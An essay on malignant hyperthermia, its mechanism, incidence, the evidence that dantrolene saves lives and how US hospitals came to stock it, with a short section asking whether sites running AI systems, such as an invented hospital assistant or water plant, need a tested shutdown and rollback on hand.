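# Keeping the antidote on site: dantrolene for malignant hyperthermia, and whether AI systems need a ready shutdown or rollback at every site

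## Malignant hyperthermia, its antidote and the question for AI systems

Malignant hyperthermia (MH) is a rare, inherited reaction to certain drugs that anaesthetists use to keep patients unconscious or relax their muscles. In a susceptible person, the drug sets off uncontrolled metabolism in the muscles, which overheats the body, raises acid and potassium levels in the blood, and can kill even a young, healthy person. One drug, dantrolene, acts directly against it. Dantrolene works best when given within minutes, and anaesthetists can seldom tell beforehand who will react, so guidelines recommend that hospitals and clinics keep it wherever they use the drugs that cause MH. Organisations that run AI systems face a similar question about whether to keep a tested means of stopping a system, or returning it to an earlier version, at each place where it acts.

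### From a drug to a runaway reaction

Between contractions, a muscle cell holds calcium in an internal store called the sarcoplasmic reticulum. The cell contracts when this calcium rushes out through a channel in the store's wall, the type 1 ryanodine receptor, which is encoded by the gene RYR1. A nerve signal changes the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, and a sensor protein in that membrane responds by pulling the channel open. Pumps then use energy to move the calcium back into the store.

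Most people susceptible to MH have inherited a variant of RYR1 that makes the channel open too readily. Efremova, Baranova and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Malignant Hyperthermia Susceptibility*, attribute about 76% of cases to this gene and about 1% to CACNA1S, the gene for part of the voltage sensor. Hardly any carriers ever notice the fault, but it causes problems when they are given a trigger drug.

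Two kinds of drug can trigger malignant hyperthermia. The first is the volatile anaesthetics, which are liquids that a vaporiser on the anaesthetic machine turns into gas for the patient to breathe. They include sevoflurane, isoflurane, desflurane, methoxyflurane and the older halothane, and *Keeping it in the family* (Bilmen and Gupta, 2025) adds ether and chloroform. The second is succinylcholine (suxamethonium in Britain), a fast muscle relaxant that anaesthetists inject, for instance when they must secure a patient's airway quickly. Nitrous oxide, xenon and intravenous anaesthetics such as propofol are safe, so a patient known to be susceptible can still have an operation.

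The two kinds of drug open the channel in different ways. Volatile anaesthetics act on it directly. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* showed that isoflurane activates even the normal channel, and that changing a single amino acid abolishes the response. Succinylcholine acts indirectly. According to the case report *Succinylcholine-induced rhabdomyolysis in a patient with RYR1 and BCHE variants*, it changes the voltage across the muscle membrane, much as a nerve signal would, and the voltage sensor then opens the channel.

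In a susceptible patient, unlike an ordinary one, calcium leaves the store faster than the pumps can return it. *JSA guideline for management of malignant hyperthermia in 2025* (Tsutsumi, Nagasaka and colleagues, 2026), from the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists, treats this as the core of the disorder. According to the British guideline, *Malignant hyperthermia 2020* (Hopkins, Girard and colleagues, 2020), the pumps then run at full capacity and rapidly consume ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The muscle speeds up its metabolism to make more ATP, so it takes up more oxygen and gives off more carbon dioxide, and the heart beats faster. At this stage the muscle may not be stiff at all.

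Once the pumps can no longer keep up, calcium rises high enough to activate the muscle's contractile filaments, and the muscle tightens and stays that way. Contraction releases much of its energy as heat, so the temperature now rises faster. Where oxygen runs short, the cells make ATP without it and produce lactic acid. Eventually their membranes fail. Potassium leaks into the blood first and can stop the heart. Larger molecules follow, including myoglobin, a muscle protein that can block the kidneys. A very high temperature also disrupts blood clotting throughout the body. The reaction may begin within ten minutes of the first exposure or only after several hours, and reactions that start early tend to progress faster.

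### A rare reaction and a much less rare fault

The usual figure for MH is about one reaction in 100,000 anaesthetics. Hamlin and Shukry (2020), in *Malignant Hyperthermia Preparedness*, take it from a study of New York State hospital records. The review *Malignant hyperthermia* (2015) reports that the study covered 12 million discharges but counted surgical procedures without recording the type of anaesthetic. Some of those patients presumably never received a trigger drug, so the rate among people who had a general anaesthetic is probably higher.

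Other estimates vary widely, and much of the variation comes from uncertainty about how many anaesthetics are given. Hopkins and colleagues get a UK rate of roughly 1 in 100,000 with one estimate of the number of general anaesthetics given each year, and 1 in 250,000 with another. Tsutsumi and colleagues give a range of 0.18 to 3.9 per 100,000. Children react more often than adults. *Real Evidence and Misconceptions about Malignant Hyperthermia in Children* (Frassanito, Sbaraglia and colleagues, 2023) puts the rates at 1 in 10,000 for children and 1 in 50,000 for adults. At any of these rates, the people who must treat MH will have little experience of it. Hamlin and Shukry estimate that most anaesthetists will see at most one case in their career.

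Textbooks and reviews have long put susceptibility to MH at 1 person in 2,000 to 3,000, a figure that *Malignant hyperthermia* traces to a report on the French population. Newer gene surveys suggest that susceptibility is more common. Efremova and colleagues estimate 1 in 807 worldwide, counting only the variants that expert panels accept as causes of MH. Tsutsumi and colleagues cite 1 in 856 to 1 in 1,075. *Population Frequency of RYR1 and CACNA1S Variants Associated with Malignant Hyperthermia* (Byon and Jeong, 2026) found 1 in 1,326 among Koreans, but that figure is based on four carriers in a database of 5,305 people and could easily change.

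So few of these people react partly because the fault does not always show itself. Tsutsumi and colleagues put its penetrance (the share of carriers in whom an inherited trait appears) at 40.6%. Applied to the older susceptibility estimate of about 1 in 2,500, that gives about 1 in 6,000, which is still far more than 1 in 100,000. To explain the rest of the gap, Efremova and colleagues point to carriers who never receive a trigger drug and to mild or atypical episodes that nobody diagnoses. It is unclear how much each contributes.

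A hospital cannot pick out the patients at risk. An uneventful anaesthetic in the past proves little, since patients have three on average before their first reaction. Family history is also of limited help, because more than 80% of reported crises occur in apparently normal children with no relevant family history, according to Frassanito and colleagues. In *European Malignant Hyperthermia Group 2025 guidelines for the investigation of malignant hyperthermia*, Rüffert, Gillies and colleagues (2025) stress that a genetic blood test can confirm the risk but cannot rule it out in a family where someone has reacted. Ruling it out requires a piece of living muscle from the thigh, which a specialist laboratory exposes to halothane and caffeine to see whether it contracts abnormally. No health service will do this before every routine operation, such as a tonsillectomy.

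### What dantrolene does, and why the gas goes off first

Dantrolene acts on the faulty channel. It reduces the flow of calcium out of the store, so the cell's pumps can clear the calcium already released. At treatment doses it has little effect on normal contraction. Tsutsumi and colleagues report that it takes effect about five minutes after injection into a vein and has a half-life of five to six hours.

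Researchers still dispute exactly how dantrolene quiets the channel. Hadiatullah, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Crystal structures of Ryanodine Receptor reveal dantrolene and azumolene interactions*, crystallised one section of the receptor with the drug attached. They used a close relative, the type 3 receptor, because the type 1 section did not form usable crystals with dantrolene. The drug sat deep in a cleft next to a stand-in for ATP, and the two sides of the cleft closed around them. When the team changed one amino acid in the type 1 version, dantrolene no longer bound. Another group, using electron microscopy, had placed the drug at a different spot in the same region; Hadiatullah and colleagues think that group mistook ATP for dantrolene. Even if they are right, it is still an inference that closing the cleft at the receptor's edge quiets the pore at its centre. Cell experiments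 do show directly that the drug suppresses the release of calcium.

The European guideline, *Recognising and managing a malignant hyperthermia crisis (v2024)* (Glahn, Girard and colleagues, 2024), lists "Stop all trigger agents" as the first step. The anaesthetist then ventilates the patient with pure oxygen at two to three times the normal rate to wash out the anaesthetic gas, calls for help, switches to intravenous anaesthesia and takes the vaporiser off the machine. After these steps, the anaesthetist gives dantrolene without waiting to confirm the diagnosis.

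Removing the trigger is sometimes enough to stop the reaction. In the British guideline, Hopkins and colleagues report that many reactions have already reversed before staff can prepare the first dose of dantrolene. Bilmen and Gupta, however, describe a cycle that continues until either the cell dies or dantrolene closes the channel. Because the guideline draws on case records, their stronger wording is probably best read as describing a reaction that is well under way.

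Switching off may fail for several reasons. BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, warns that traces of the gas may reach the patient for more than an hour after the vaporiser is removed, because modern machines hold a larger reservoir of it than older ones did. Charcoal filters on the breathing circuit remove most of this leftover gas, where a hospital has them. Succinylcholine can't be switched off once it has been injected. Some reactions become visible only after the anaesthetist has turned the gas off, in one likely case 40 minutes later, so that step is no longer available as a response.

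The reaction also reinforces itself through heat. *Heat-hypersensitive mutants of ryanodine receptor type 1 revealed by microscopic heating* describes experiments in which researchers warmed cells with an infrared laser while watching their calcium under a microscope. Heat alone opened the channel, and it opened the MH variants more readily than the normal form. So heat from the muscle releases calcium, which makes the muscle produce more heat, whether or not any anaesthetic remains. Hopkins and colleagues therefore want staff to remove the trigger, give dantrolene and cool the patient at the same time. They worry when stiffness spreads through the body during a reaction, because it probably means the patient is approaching a stage that no treatment will reverse.

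### Stopping an AI system and putting back an earlier one

Describing the same problem in AI requires a few terms. The *developer* is the organisation that makes an AI model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or water company. A *hosted model* runs on the provider's computers, and the deployer reaches it over a network. A *local model* runs on the deployer's own machines.

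A *stop*, or shutdown, ends the system's ability to act. If a system can send orders only through one account, closing that account is a stop, even if the computer stays on. A *rollback* returns the system to an earlier version, configuration or state, such as last month's model or the instructions it had before somebody edited them. To roll back, the deployer needs a *known-good version*, an earlier version that someone has tested, kept and shown to run. An old file that nobody has loaded since the last upgrade does not qualify. The *fallback* is how people get the work done while the AI system is off.

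Stopping an AI system resembles closing the vaporiser, and rolling it back is a bit like changing to an anaesthetic that does not trigger MH. Neither is much like dantrolene, which works on harm already under way inside the patient. Stopping an AI system does not undo what it has already done. The medical case can still offer experience with keeping a seldom-used remedy in working order at the place of danger, at some expense. Whether that arrangement suits AI depends a good deal on the site, and two invented sites will serve as test cases.

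A hospital might use an assistant that reads patients' records, drafts prescriptions and sends them to the pharmacy. A hosted model writes the drafts, and the hospital, as deployer, runs the software that links the model to the records and to the pharmacy's ordering system. If the assistant starts to get doses wrong for patients with weak kidneys after the developer updates the model, the hospital can withdraw the assistant's permission to send orders and restore its own earlier settings. It can bring back the previous model only if the provider still offers it. Doctors can write the prescriptions themselves if enough of them are on shift. Someone also has to trace the prescriptions that went out before anyone noticed the errors.

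A town's water plant might use a local model, running on a computer in the control room, to read the flow and quality sensors and set the pumps that add chlorine and other treatment chemicals. The operators can disconnect the model from the pumps without asking anyone, and they can keep last month's version on a disk beside the current one. Nobody else can do this for them, because the developer has no connection to the machine and may not know that the plant exists. If the operators stop the model and have no fallback, the pumps either halt or continue at the last setting, and either could be dangerous. They need a simple controller with a fixed rate, or a person who still knows how to set the dose by hand. Stopping the model also doesn't correct water it has already overdosed, which is in the tank or on its way to people's taps.

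The hospital could perhaps leave part of the job to its provider, much as a small clinic might hope to borrow dantrolene from a larger neighbour, but the water plant has no one to rely on in this way. Should each of these sites keep its own tested way to stop its AI system and roll it back, as each anaesthetic site keeps dantrolene?

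## How many deaths a ready supply prevents

The case for keeping dantrolene at every site depends on how many deaths this prevents. No randomised trial has measured that, and probably none will, because MH is rare and comes without warning, and no doctor who suspected it would withhold the only antidote from half the patients. The Malignant Hyperthermia Association of the United States (MHAUS), a non-profit that advises hospitals on the disorder, grades the evidence for its own recommendation as level 3 or 4 on the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine scale, well below randomised trials. Most of that evidence consists of case records that doctors chose to publish or send to a registry.

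### Death rates before dantrolene, and the 1982 study

Britt and Kalow (1970), in *Malignant Hyperthermia: A Statistical Review*, put the death rate at 64%. They used published reports and cases colleagues had described to them, which had enough detail to summarise 89 patients. Tsutsumi and colleagues give a rate of 70 to 80% for Japan in the 1960s, and reviews commonly quote 60 to 80% for the years before dantrolene. The rate is now 10% or less among Japanese patients who receive the drug.

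Subtracting the new death rate from the old ones gives a gap of 50 to 70 percentage points, but attributing all of it to dantrolene ignores everything else that has changed in anaesthesia since the 1960s. The cases being counted have changed too. Britt and Kalow described a condition of fever and, often, stiff muscles, which are signs of an advanced reaction. Toyota, Kondo and colleagues (2023) analysed recent Japanese cases in *Rapid Dantrolene Administration with Body Temperature Monitoring Is Associated with Decreased Mortality*, and the first sign in about half the patients was a rise in exhaled carbon dioxide. Few anaesthetists in the 1960s could monitor that, so they would have caught severe reactions late and missed many mild ones. Some of today's survivors would therefore not have appeared in the old figures.

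*Dantrolene in human malignant hyperthermia* (1982) reports a study in which anaesthetists at 65 institutions treated 21 patients with injectable dantrolene. Eight patients with definite MH and three with probable MH received the drug as the protocol required, at an average dose of 2.5 mg per kilogram of body weight, and all eleven recovered without lasting harm. The investigators excluded another six because their diagnoses were doubtful; these patients also survived. The remaining four had definite MH but received dantrolene more than 24 hours after diagnosis, and three of them died.

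The study had no untreated group, so the investigators compared their eleven patients with the death rate expected from earlier cases. If that rate was 64%, the chance of all eleven surviving was about 1 in 76,000. If better care had already lowered it to 30%, the chance was still only about 2%. The result is therefore good evidence that dantrolene helps, but much weaker evidence of how much, because even if a quarter of treated patients died on average, all eleven would survive about 4% of the time.

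The four patients treated late are poor evidence of how much harm delay does. A patient who had recovered by the next day would hardly have been given dantrolene, so these four were probably already doing badly.

### China, where most patients went without

Few Chinese hospitals kept dantrolene during the decades that followed, so China has an unusually large group of recent patients who never received it. Gong (2021), in *Malignant hyperthermia when dantrolene is not readily available*, collected 92 cases from Chinese journals covering 1985 to 2020, and 42 of the patients died.

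The split between treated and untreated patients has to be worked out from Gong's tables. Among untreated patients, 33 of 59 died up to 2010 and 9 of 25 died from 2011 onwards. In total, 42 of the 84 untreated patients died, or half. These were the only deaths in the series, so all eight patients who received dantrolene survived. If the drug made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the survivors is about 0.6%.

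Publication bias is a bigger worry than chance. These are published case reports, and a doctor who managed to find dantrolene and save the patient has more reason to publish than one who found it but could not save the patient.

The death rate among patients not given dantrolene also fell between the two periods, from 55.9% to 36.0%. If the fall is real, Chinese hospitals prevented about 20 deaths per 100 cases by other means, perhaps earlier recognition and better intensive care. Any comparison with the 1960s would then overstate dantrolene's effect by at least that much. But there were so few cases that a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

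Another set of Chinese cases makes the 36.0% look too low. Tan, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Features of Suspected Malignant Hyperthermia in China from 2015 to 2020*, surveyed members of an emergency group on the messaging app WeChat, where anaesthetists ask for advice and look for hospitals that can lend dantrolene. Of 58 patients with suspected MH, 14 received the drug and 3 of them died (21%). Of the 44 who did not receive it, 28 died (64%). The survey relied on memory, and 22 of the 58 records were incomplete because the doctors could not recall the details. The years overlap with Gong's later period, yet the death rate among untreated patients is almost twice as high. Doctors may prefer to publish cases that ended well, and they may be more likely to ask an emergency group for help when a case is going badly, so the true rate could lie between the two. *The First National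 Remote Emergency System for Malignant Hyperthermia (MH-NRES) in China* cites a longer count from the same group, with 136 events over 35 years and a death rate of 55.9%.

### Patients who die before the drug arrives

Gong's data suggest a more serious bias. Of the 50 survivors, 13 had blood purification, in which a machine filters the blood much as in dialysis, compared with only 3 of the 42 patients who died. Gong takes this as a sign that protecting the kidneys matters, and it may well be. But connecting a patient to the machine takes time, and someone who dies in the first hour won't receive the treatment, so it would look useful even if it did nothing.

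The same is true of dantrolene at sites that don't stock it, where a patient who dies before the drug arrives counts as untreated.

Tan and Teng's 58 patients show how much this could matter. Suppose that in ten of the 28 untreated deaths, the hospital had sent for dantrolene but the patient died before it came. Counting those ten with the patients who did receive the drug gives 13 deaths among 24 people (54%), compared with 18 among the other 34 (53%). So even if dantrolene were useless, ten such deaths would be enough to create the entire apparent benefit. The number ten is invented, but it is not absurd for a country where the drug often had to come from another hospital.

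This bias should be weaker where the drug is already in the building, because fewer patients die during a short wait. The figures from Japan and North America are therefore useful, although hardly any patients there go without dantrolene, which leaves few untreated cases to compare with.

### Japan and North America, where most patients got the drug

Toyota and colleagues selected 128 reactions between 1995 and 2020 from a national database at Hiroshima University, all scored as "very likely" or "almost certain" MH on the standard clinical scale. Four of the 13 patients who did not receive dantrolene died (31%), compared with 11 of the 115 who did (9.6%). This gap of 21 percentage points is less than half the gap Gong reported.

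Thirteen people is a very small sample. If one more of them had survived, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual test, and a rough margin of error around the 21-point difference runs from slightly below zero to 47. It is also unclear why these thirteen did not receive dantrolene. Some may have died before anyone could prepare a dose, which would exaggerate the drug's benefit. Others may have had reactions mild enough to subside without it, which would understate the benefit. All the deaths in the series happened by 2012, so the death rate for treated patients today may well be below 9.6%.

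In North America, doctors report reactions voluntarily to a registry connected with MHAUS. *Cardiac Arrests and Deaths Associated with Malignant Hyperthermia in North America* found 4 deaths in 291 events between 1987 and 2006, or 1.4%. *Malignant hyperthermia deaths related to inadequate temperature monitoring, 2007-2012* (2014) found 8 deaths in 84 events between 2007 and 2012, or 9.5%. Four of those eight deaths followed anaesthetics in clinics that are not part of a hospital.

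The death rate rose almost sevenfold between the two periods, although the antidote was the same. The registry gained 14 or 15 qualifying events a year throughout, so a collapse in reporting does not explain the rise. The later analysis links the deaths to poor temperature monitoring, but doctors may also have become more willing to report a death. With only twelve deaths in total, it is hard to choose between these explanations. The registry does show that people still die of MH in countries where dantrolene is widely available.

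The registry is weak evidence of what happens without dantrolene. *Clinical Presentation, Treatment, and Complications of Malignant Hyperthermia in North America* (Green Larach, Gronert and colleagues, 2010) reports 22 registry patients who survived without the drug. Even if all four deaths from those years had been in untreated patients, only 4 of 26 would have died, or about 15%. Presumably most of the 22 had reactions that reversed once the anaesthetist turned off the gas.

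Records from American veterans' hospitals show no benefit from dantrolene. In *Intravenous dantrolene in hypermetabolic syndromes*, 1 of 13 treated patients with a diagnosis of MH died, as did 1 of 19 untreated patients. The investigators suspect that many of the untreated patients had mild reactions or a different illness. This is plausible because an earlier study suggested that only about a quarter of the cases hospitals recorded as MH were genuine.

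| Source | Deaths without dantrolene | Deaths with dantrolene | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong, China, 1985–2020 | 42 of 84 (50%) | 0 of 8 (0%) | 50 |
| Tan and colleagues, China, 2015–2020 | 28 of 44 (64%) | 3 of 14 (21%) | 42 |
| Toyota and colleagues, Japan, 1995–2020 | 4 of 13 (31%) | 11 of 115 (10%) | 21 |
| *Intravenous dantrolene in hypermetabolic syndromes*, US veterans | 1 of 19 (5%) | 1 of 13 (8%) | −2 |

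Much of the spread comes from differences among the untreated patients. In the Chinese data, these include people who were dying while their doctors searched for the drug, while in the American data they include people who hardly needed it. Poland falls in between. *Malignant hyperthermia in Poland* (Cieniewicz and Trzebicki, 2023) surveyed 238 anaesthesia departments, only a fifth of which stocked dantrolene. The departments reported ten reactions between 2014 and 2019, and eight of the ten patients survived. Ten patients are too few to settle much, but two deaths in ten is far below the death rates of the 1960s.

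### What a delay costs

A hospital keeps dantrolene on site so it can give the drug quickly. Most of the evidence on faster treatment concerns complications, such as kidney failure or disordered clotting, because there are too few deaths to analyse.

Green Larach and colleagues found complications in 63 of 181 registry patients (35%), not counting deaths, cardiac arrests or recurrent reactions. Every 30 minutes of delay in giving dantrolene multiplied the likelihood of a complication by 1.6. Such multipliers normally apply to the odds, so a patient with a 20% risk after prompt treatment would face a risk of about 29% after another half hour and 39% after an hour.

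A much more alarming figure is that complications reach 100% when dantrolene is delayed by more than 50 minutes. *Succinylcholine use and dantrolene availability for malignant hyperthermia treatment* (Larach, Klumpner and colleagues, 2019), an analysis of three databases and the published literature, includes this figure. The team cited an earlier Canadian study as its source when replying to critics in an exchange of letters, *Succinylcholine Use and Dantrolene Availability* (2019). MHAUS quotes the same Canadian data, in which patients with complications had waited 23.5 minutes for dantrolene, compared with 15.0 minutes for those without. According to the trade publication Hospital Pharmacy Europe, fewer than 20% of patients had complications when they got the drug after 10 to 19 minutes.

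Because typical waits were that short, few of the Canadian patients can have waited more than 50 minutes, so the 100% probably describes a handful of people. All 129 people in the study survived, so it can't be used to measure how delay affects the risk of dying. The 2019 team repeated the figure, and many of its members were unpaid volunteers for MHAUS who had helped draft its advice on stocking dantrolene. MHAUS receives money from companies, including a maker of the drug. The team declared these ties, and they don't make the figure wrong. Still, 50 minutes is better read as a warning about delay than as a sharp threshold.

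The best evidence on deaths is again Japanese. Among treated patients, the median time from the first sign of MH to dantrolene was 45 minutes in those who survived and 100 minutes in those who died. Their temperatures at treatment were 39.1°C and 41.6°C. These differences are large, but the records give the delay for only 43 of the 104 treated survivors and 5 of the 11 treated patients who died. Toyota and colleagues also fitted a four-factor statistical model, in which delay and temperature at treatment both predicted death. Five deaths are too few for such a model, so it adds little to the plain comparison.

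In the 2015–2020 Chinese survey, survival also fell as the wait for dantrolene grew longer, though a trend that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The patients' temperatures are perhaps more persuasive evidence. They dropped to normal within an hour in the three patients who received dantrolene quickly, but stayed high for several hours in the other eleven, who got it late.

None of these studies can separate the effect of a late dose from that of a late diagnosis. A team that takes an hour to recognise MH gives dantrolene an hour late and also leaves the anaesthetic gas on for that hour. In the North American registry, patients who breathed the anaesthetic longer before getting dantrolene reached higher temperatures, and Green Larach and colleagues found that every extra 2°C multiplied the likelihood of complications by 2.9. Some of the harm attributed to late dantrolene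 therefore comes from the gas, and a hospital could not prevent that part by keeping the drug closer.

### Having the drug, and having it early

In December 2022, doctors at West China Hospital introduced a WeChat tool that helps anaesthetists diagnose MH, guides them through treatment and finds the nearest hospital with dantrolene to spare. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Mobile National Remote Emergency System for Malignant Hyperthermia*, compared patients treated before and after the tool was introduced. Deaths fell from 19 of 34 patients (56%) to 1 of 14 (7%). The share who received dantrolene rose from 44% to 79%, and the typical wait for it fell from four hours to about two.

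Wider use of dantrolene can't account for the whole improvement. An extra 35 patients in every 100 received the drug. Even if all of them would have died without it and all of them lived, the death rate would have fallen by 35 percentage points, but it fell by 49. The rest must have come from shorter waits, better advice, chance, or differences in which patients the team counted. The diagnostic criteria also included a good response to dantrolene, so treated patients who recovered were more likely to enter the data than those who didn't.

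Judging by the individual records, a late dose of dantrolene is probably still well worth giving. All eleven patients who received the drug after the launch survived, although nine of them had waited more than 50 minutes and one had waited almost seven hours. Twelve of the group's thirteen survivors made a good recovery. However, the eleven treated patients had all lived long enough to receive a dose, which may partly explain why they survived.

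For a hospital that could borrow dantrolene from a neighbour, the relevant comparison is between a dose within minutes and a dose within a few hours. Nobody has directly measured the difference in deaths. In the 2015–2020 Chinese survey, 21% of treated patients died, and most of those treated got the drug late. In Japan, where patients usually got it sooner, just under 10% died. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that keeping the drug on site lowers mortality by about ten percentage points compared with fetching it, but they come from different hospitals in different countries, and the Chinese figure is based on 14 people.

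The estimate of the gap in death rates between prompt dantrolene and none is somewhat firmer. A gap of zero is hard to believe, because the drug acts on the channel that causes the reaction, all eleven patients in the 1982 study recovered, and temperatures fell within the hour in the Chinese patients who got it quickly. A gap of 50 to 70 points is not credible for a modern hospital, because it depends on death rates from the 1960s. Gong's 50 points and the later survey's 42 probably include many patients who died too soon for any drug to reach them. For a definite, worsening reaction in a hospital with modern monitoring and intensive care, 20 to 40 points is a defensible range, and the lower end is safer for planning. That range would mean a death rate of roughly 30 to 50% without the drug and 10% with it.

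At the usual estimate of one reaction per 100,000 anaesthetics, a million anaesthetics cause ten reactions, and prompt dantrolene would prevent two to four deaths among them. A hospital that gives 10,000 general anaesthetics a year would see a reaction about once a decade and save a life with its dantrolene once every 25 to 50 years. Across the range of reaction rates that Tsutsumi and colleagues report, the number of deaths prevented per million could be anywhere from below one to sixteen. The number would also be lower if some of the counted reactions are mild ones that stop when the gas is turned off. If a neighbouring hospital could deliver the drug within a few hours, keeping it on site would prevent only about one more death per million anaesthetics than borrowing it.

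## How dantrolene reached operating theatres, and where it did not

A hospital that expects to need dantrolene about once a decade has little reason to buy it on its own initiative, and most of what it buys will expire unused. In the United States, affected families, anaesthetists and the manufacturer persuaded hospitals to stock it, and inspectors now check that they do. In China, most hospitals still had none in 2022, more than forty years after American regulators approved the drug.

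### From a family in Melbourne to an approved drug

In 1960, two Melbourne doctors, Michael Denborough and Roger Lovell, published the first description of MH in a brief report in the Lancet. Their patient, Ron Evans, had nearly died under an anaesthetic, and he told them that relatives had died during or after theirs. There was no antidote, even if a team recognised the signs. According to MHAUS's thirtieth-anniversary history, MH became a recognised condition only later in the decade, when Beverley Britt, Werner Kalow and their colleagues described many more cases in Canada and the American Midwest.

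Chemists first made dantrolene in 1967, and doctors initially prescribed it by mouth for muscle spasticity, according to *Systematic analysis of adverse reactions associated with dantrolene treatment*. MHAUS's *Past, Present and Future of Dantrolene* credits its use against MH to Keith Ellis, a scientist at Norwich Eaton, a small drug company in upstate New York. Ellis noticed that animals injected with the compound went limp and motionless but kept breathing. In the laboratory he found that it acted on neither the nerves nor the junction between nerve and muscle, suggesting that it acted on the muscle. Ellis had been following the research on MH, a disorder that starts in muscle, and wanted to try the drug against it.

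Gai Harrison, a researcher in South Africa, kept pigs that were susceptible to MH. He had tried many compounds on them with limited success, but dantrolene reversed the reaction quickly and reliably. Harrison could trigger a reaction in a pig whenever he wanted to test a treatment, which doctors could not do in patients. Researchers learned of his results at a workshop in Denver in 1975.

There was still no injectable version, so doctors crushed the tablets to make their own. The company then developed one, and Mary Elizabeth Kolb, who handled its approval, arranged for certain hospitals to have it. Within a few years, these hospitals had treated about 30 patients with definite or presumed MH. A panel reviewed the cases and judged the drug effective, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1979. The 1982 study of 21 patients came out of this work.

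Approval allowed the company to sell dantrolene, but no hospital had to buy it.

### The families' association, its hotline and the registry

MHAUS began after a young man named Dick Davidson died of MH in Chicago. He had fallen on an icy street and had an operation to repair the fracture. His aunt, Suellen Gallamore, took the muscle test and learned that she was susceptible too, but she found hardly anyone who could tell her whether she could safely have an anaesthetic or how to make sure her doctors were prepared. She telephoned Davidson's father, two other men, one whose son had died of MH and one whose daughter had nearly died, and Henry Rosenberg, the anaesthetist whose laboratory had tested her. The five of them founded the association in 1981 and intended patients, rather than professionals, to set its agenda.

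Their main task was to make MH known. Anaesthetists at the national meeting still came to the association's stand to ask what malignant hyperthermia was. In 1982 Gallamore started a newsletter that went by post to hospitals and anaesthetists. She ran the office from her basement.

The hotline also dates from 1982. An anaesthetist facing a suspected reaction could ring a volunteer specialist at any hour, free of charge. By the thirtieth anniversary the specialists had taken about 16,000 calls, or roughly 600 a year. The North American case registry gained only 14 or 15 qualifying reactions a year, so most callers were probably dealing with something else or never reported their case. The service may well have helped these callers too, since a specialist can also advise against giving the drug. But MHAUS, in its history, calls the number of lives saved "impossible to conjecture". A comparison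 of patients whose doctors did and didn't ring would be hard to interpret, because doctors may be more likely to ring about the worst cases.

The registry started separately, in 1987. Its first director, Marilyn Green Larach, had struggled to extract research data from incomplete hospital records, and her husband told her to stop complaining and set up a registry. Larach recalls in *A Brief History* that MHAUS could not afford to support the registry at first, so it operated as an independent non-profit at Penn State University until 1995, when it became a subsidiary of MHAUS to save money. Doctors reported each reaction on standard forms. To decide which reports described real MH, the registry had eleven experts develop a scoring scale over seven rounds of faxes in 18 months. Toyota and colleagues used a clinical scale of this kind to select their Japanese cases.

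By March 2018 the registry had enrolled more than 725 people and supported 25 published papers. One was the 2010 study linking delay to complications, which Hamlin and Shukry cite alongside MHAUS's advice to have supplies ready within ten minutes. MHAUS had begun urging hospitals to stock dantrolene nearly thirty years before that study, which provided the best American data on delay.

### The manufacturer's part

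Much of the early money came from the manufacturer. Procter & Gamble, which had bought Norwich Eaton, gave MHAUS unrestricted grants and space in its exhibition booth at the anaesthetists' national meeting. Both companies and the American Society of Anesthesiologists also supported the registry. When Gallamore moved away, MHAUS chose Richard Hillman as its next executive director. He had been the brand manager for Dantrium, the company's version of dantrolene. The association later moved to the town where he lived, near Norwich. Its list of past board members includes Ellis and Kolb.

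This support greatly extended the association's reach. A few families working from a basement could hardly have paid for long to send a newsletter to hospitals across the country, and Hillman already knew how to sell hospitals a drug they hoped never to use. The company's commercial interest largely matched the families' wishes, because the company and the families both wanted dantrolene wherever anaesthetists used trigger drugs.

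Independence suffered, though, most clearly in the amount hospitals were told to buy. Procter & Gamble and its advisers decided that a site should buy at least 36 vials, which cost over $2,000 and expired after 28 months. The company and MHAUS then jointly urged every hospital, surgery centre and doctor's office using trigger drugs to hold a full supply. No other company sold dantrolene in the United States until 2007, so for the drug's first 28 years on the market, the money from every purchase made on this advice went to MHAUS's main financial supporter.

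MHAUS also told hospitals that more than half of patients would die without dantrolene and fewer than 5% with it. That is a difference of at least 45 percentage points, while the evidence now supports 20 to 40. Even a 20-point reduction in deaths is a strong reason to keep the drug within reach. Much of the evidence for the benefit comes from Japan and China, so the company's influence is a better reason to question how much each site should hold than to question whether dantrolene works. MHAUS no longer favours any one product. Its *MH Readiness Feedback from Multiple Facilities* sets only one fixed requirement, a sufficient supply within ten minutes, in whatever form the facility prefers.

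### How American advice acquired force

MHAUS's *Who Should Stock Dantrolene?* recommends the drug for all facilities that administer trigger drugs, including surgery centres and offices, but MHAUS cannot enforce this. The pressure to comply comes from organisations that control payment and accreditation.

The largest of these is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. A surgery centre must meet CMS's conditions to receive Medicare payments. The regulation requires emergency equipment that is immediately available, appropriate for the centre's patients and properly maintained, but it doesn't mention dantrolene. CMS's guidance for inspectors adds that a centre using anaesthetics that carry a risk of MH should have the medications to treat it, "based on nationally recognized guidelines".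 Inspectors ask how the centre chose its supplies, whether staff know where they are, whether any have expired, and what would happen if two patients had emergencies at once.

In practice, the nationally recognised guidelines are largely MHAUS's. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California learned this when CMS cited its surgery centre for holding too little dantrolene. According to *Failure to Stock ASC With Recommended Amount of Dantrolene Brings CMS Citation*, in Becker's ASC Review, the inspectors expected 36 vials. The hospital's vice president for quality and patient safety was surprised, because that number comes from MHAUS and appears nowhere in the regulations. A manufacturer and its advisers had settled on the quantity decades earlier, and inspectors now treated it much like a federal rule.

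Private accreditors add their own checks, and CMS approves some of them to inspect on its behalf. According to an undated summary, *What is required by accrediting groups?*, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals and other facilities, asks in general terms for available emergency drugs and competent staff. The Accreditation Association for Ambulatory Health Care (AAAHC) requires written protocols, the drugs and a drill at least once a year. A third accreditor, now called QUAD A, requires MHAUS's treatment instructions on the emergency cart and lets a facility keep part of its supply elsewhere if another source agrees in writing to deliver it within 15 minutes. QUAD A's *Essentials of a Malignant Hyperthermia Drill in the Outpatient Surgery Facility* tells facilities to expect an inspector to ask staff about their roles and look for evidence that someone mixed at least one expired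 vial during the drill.

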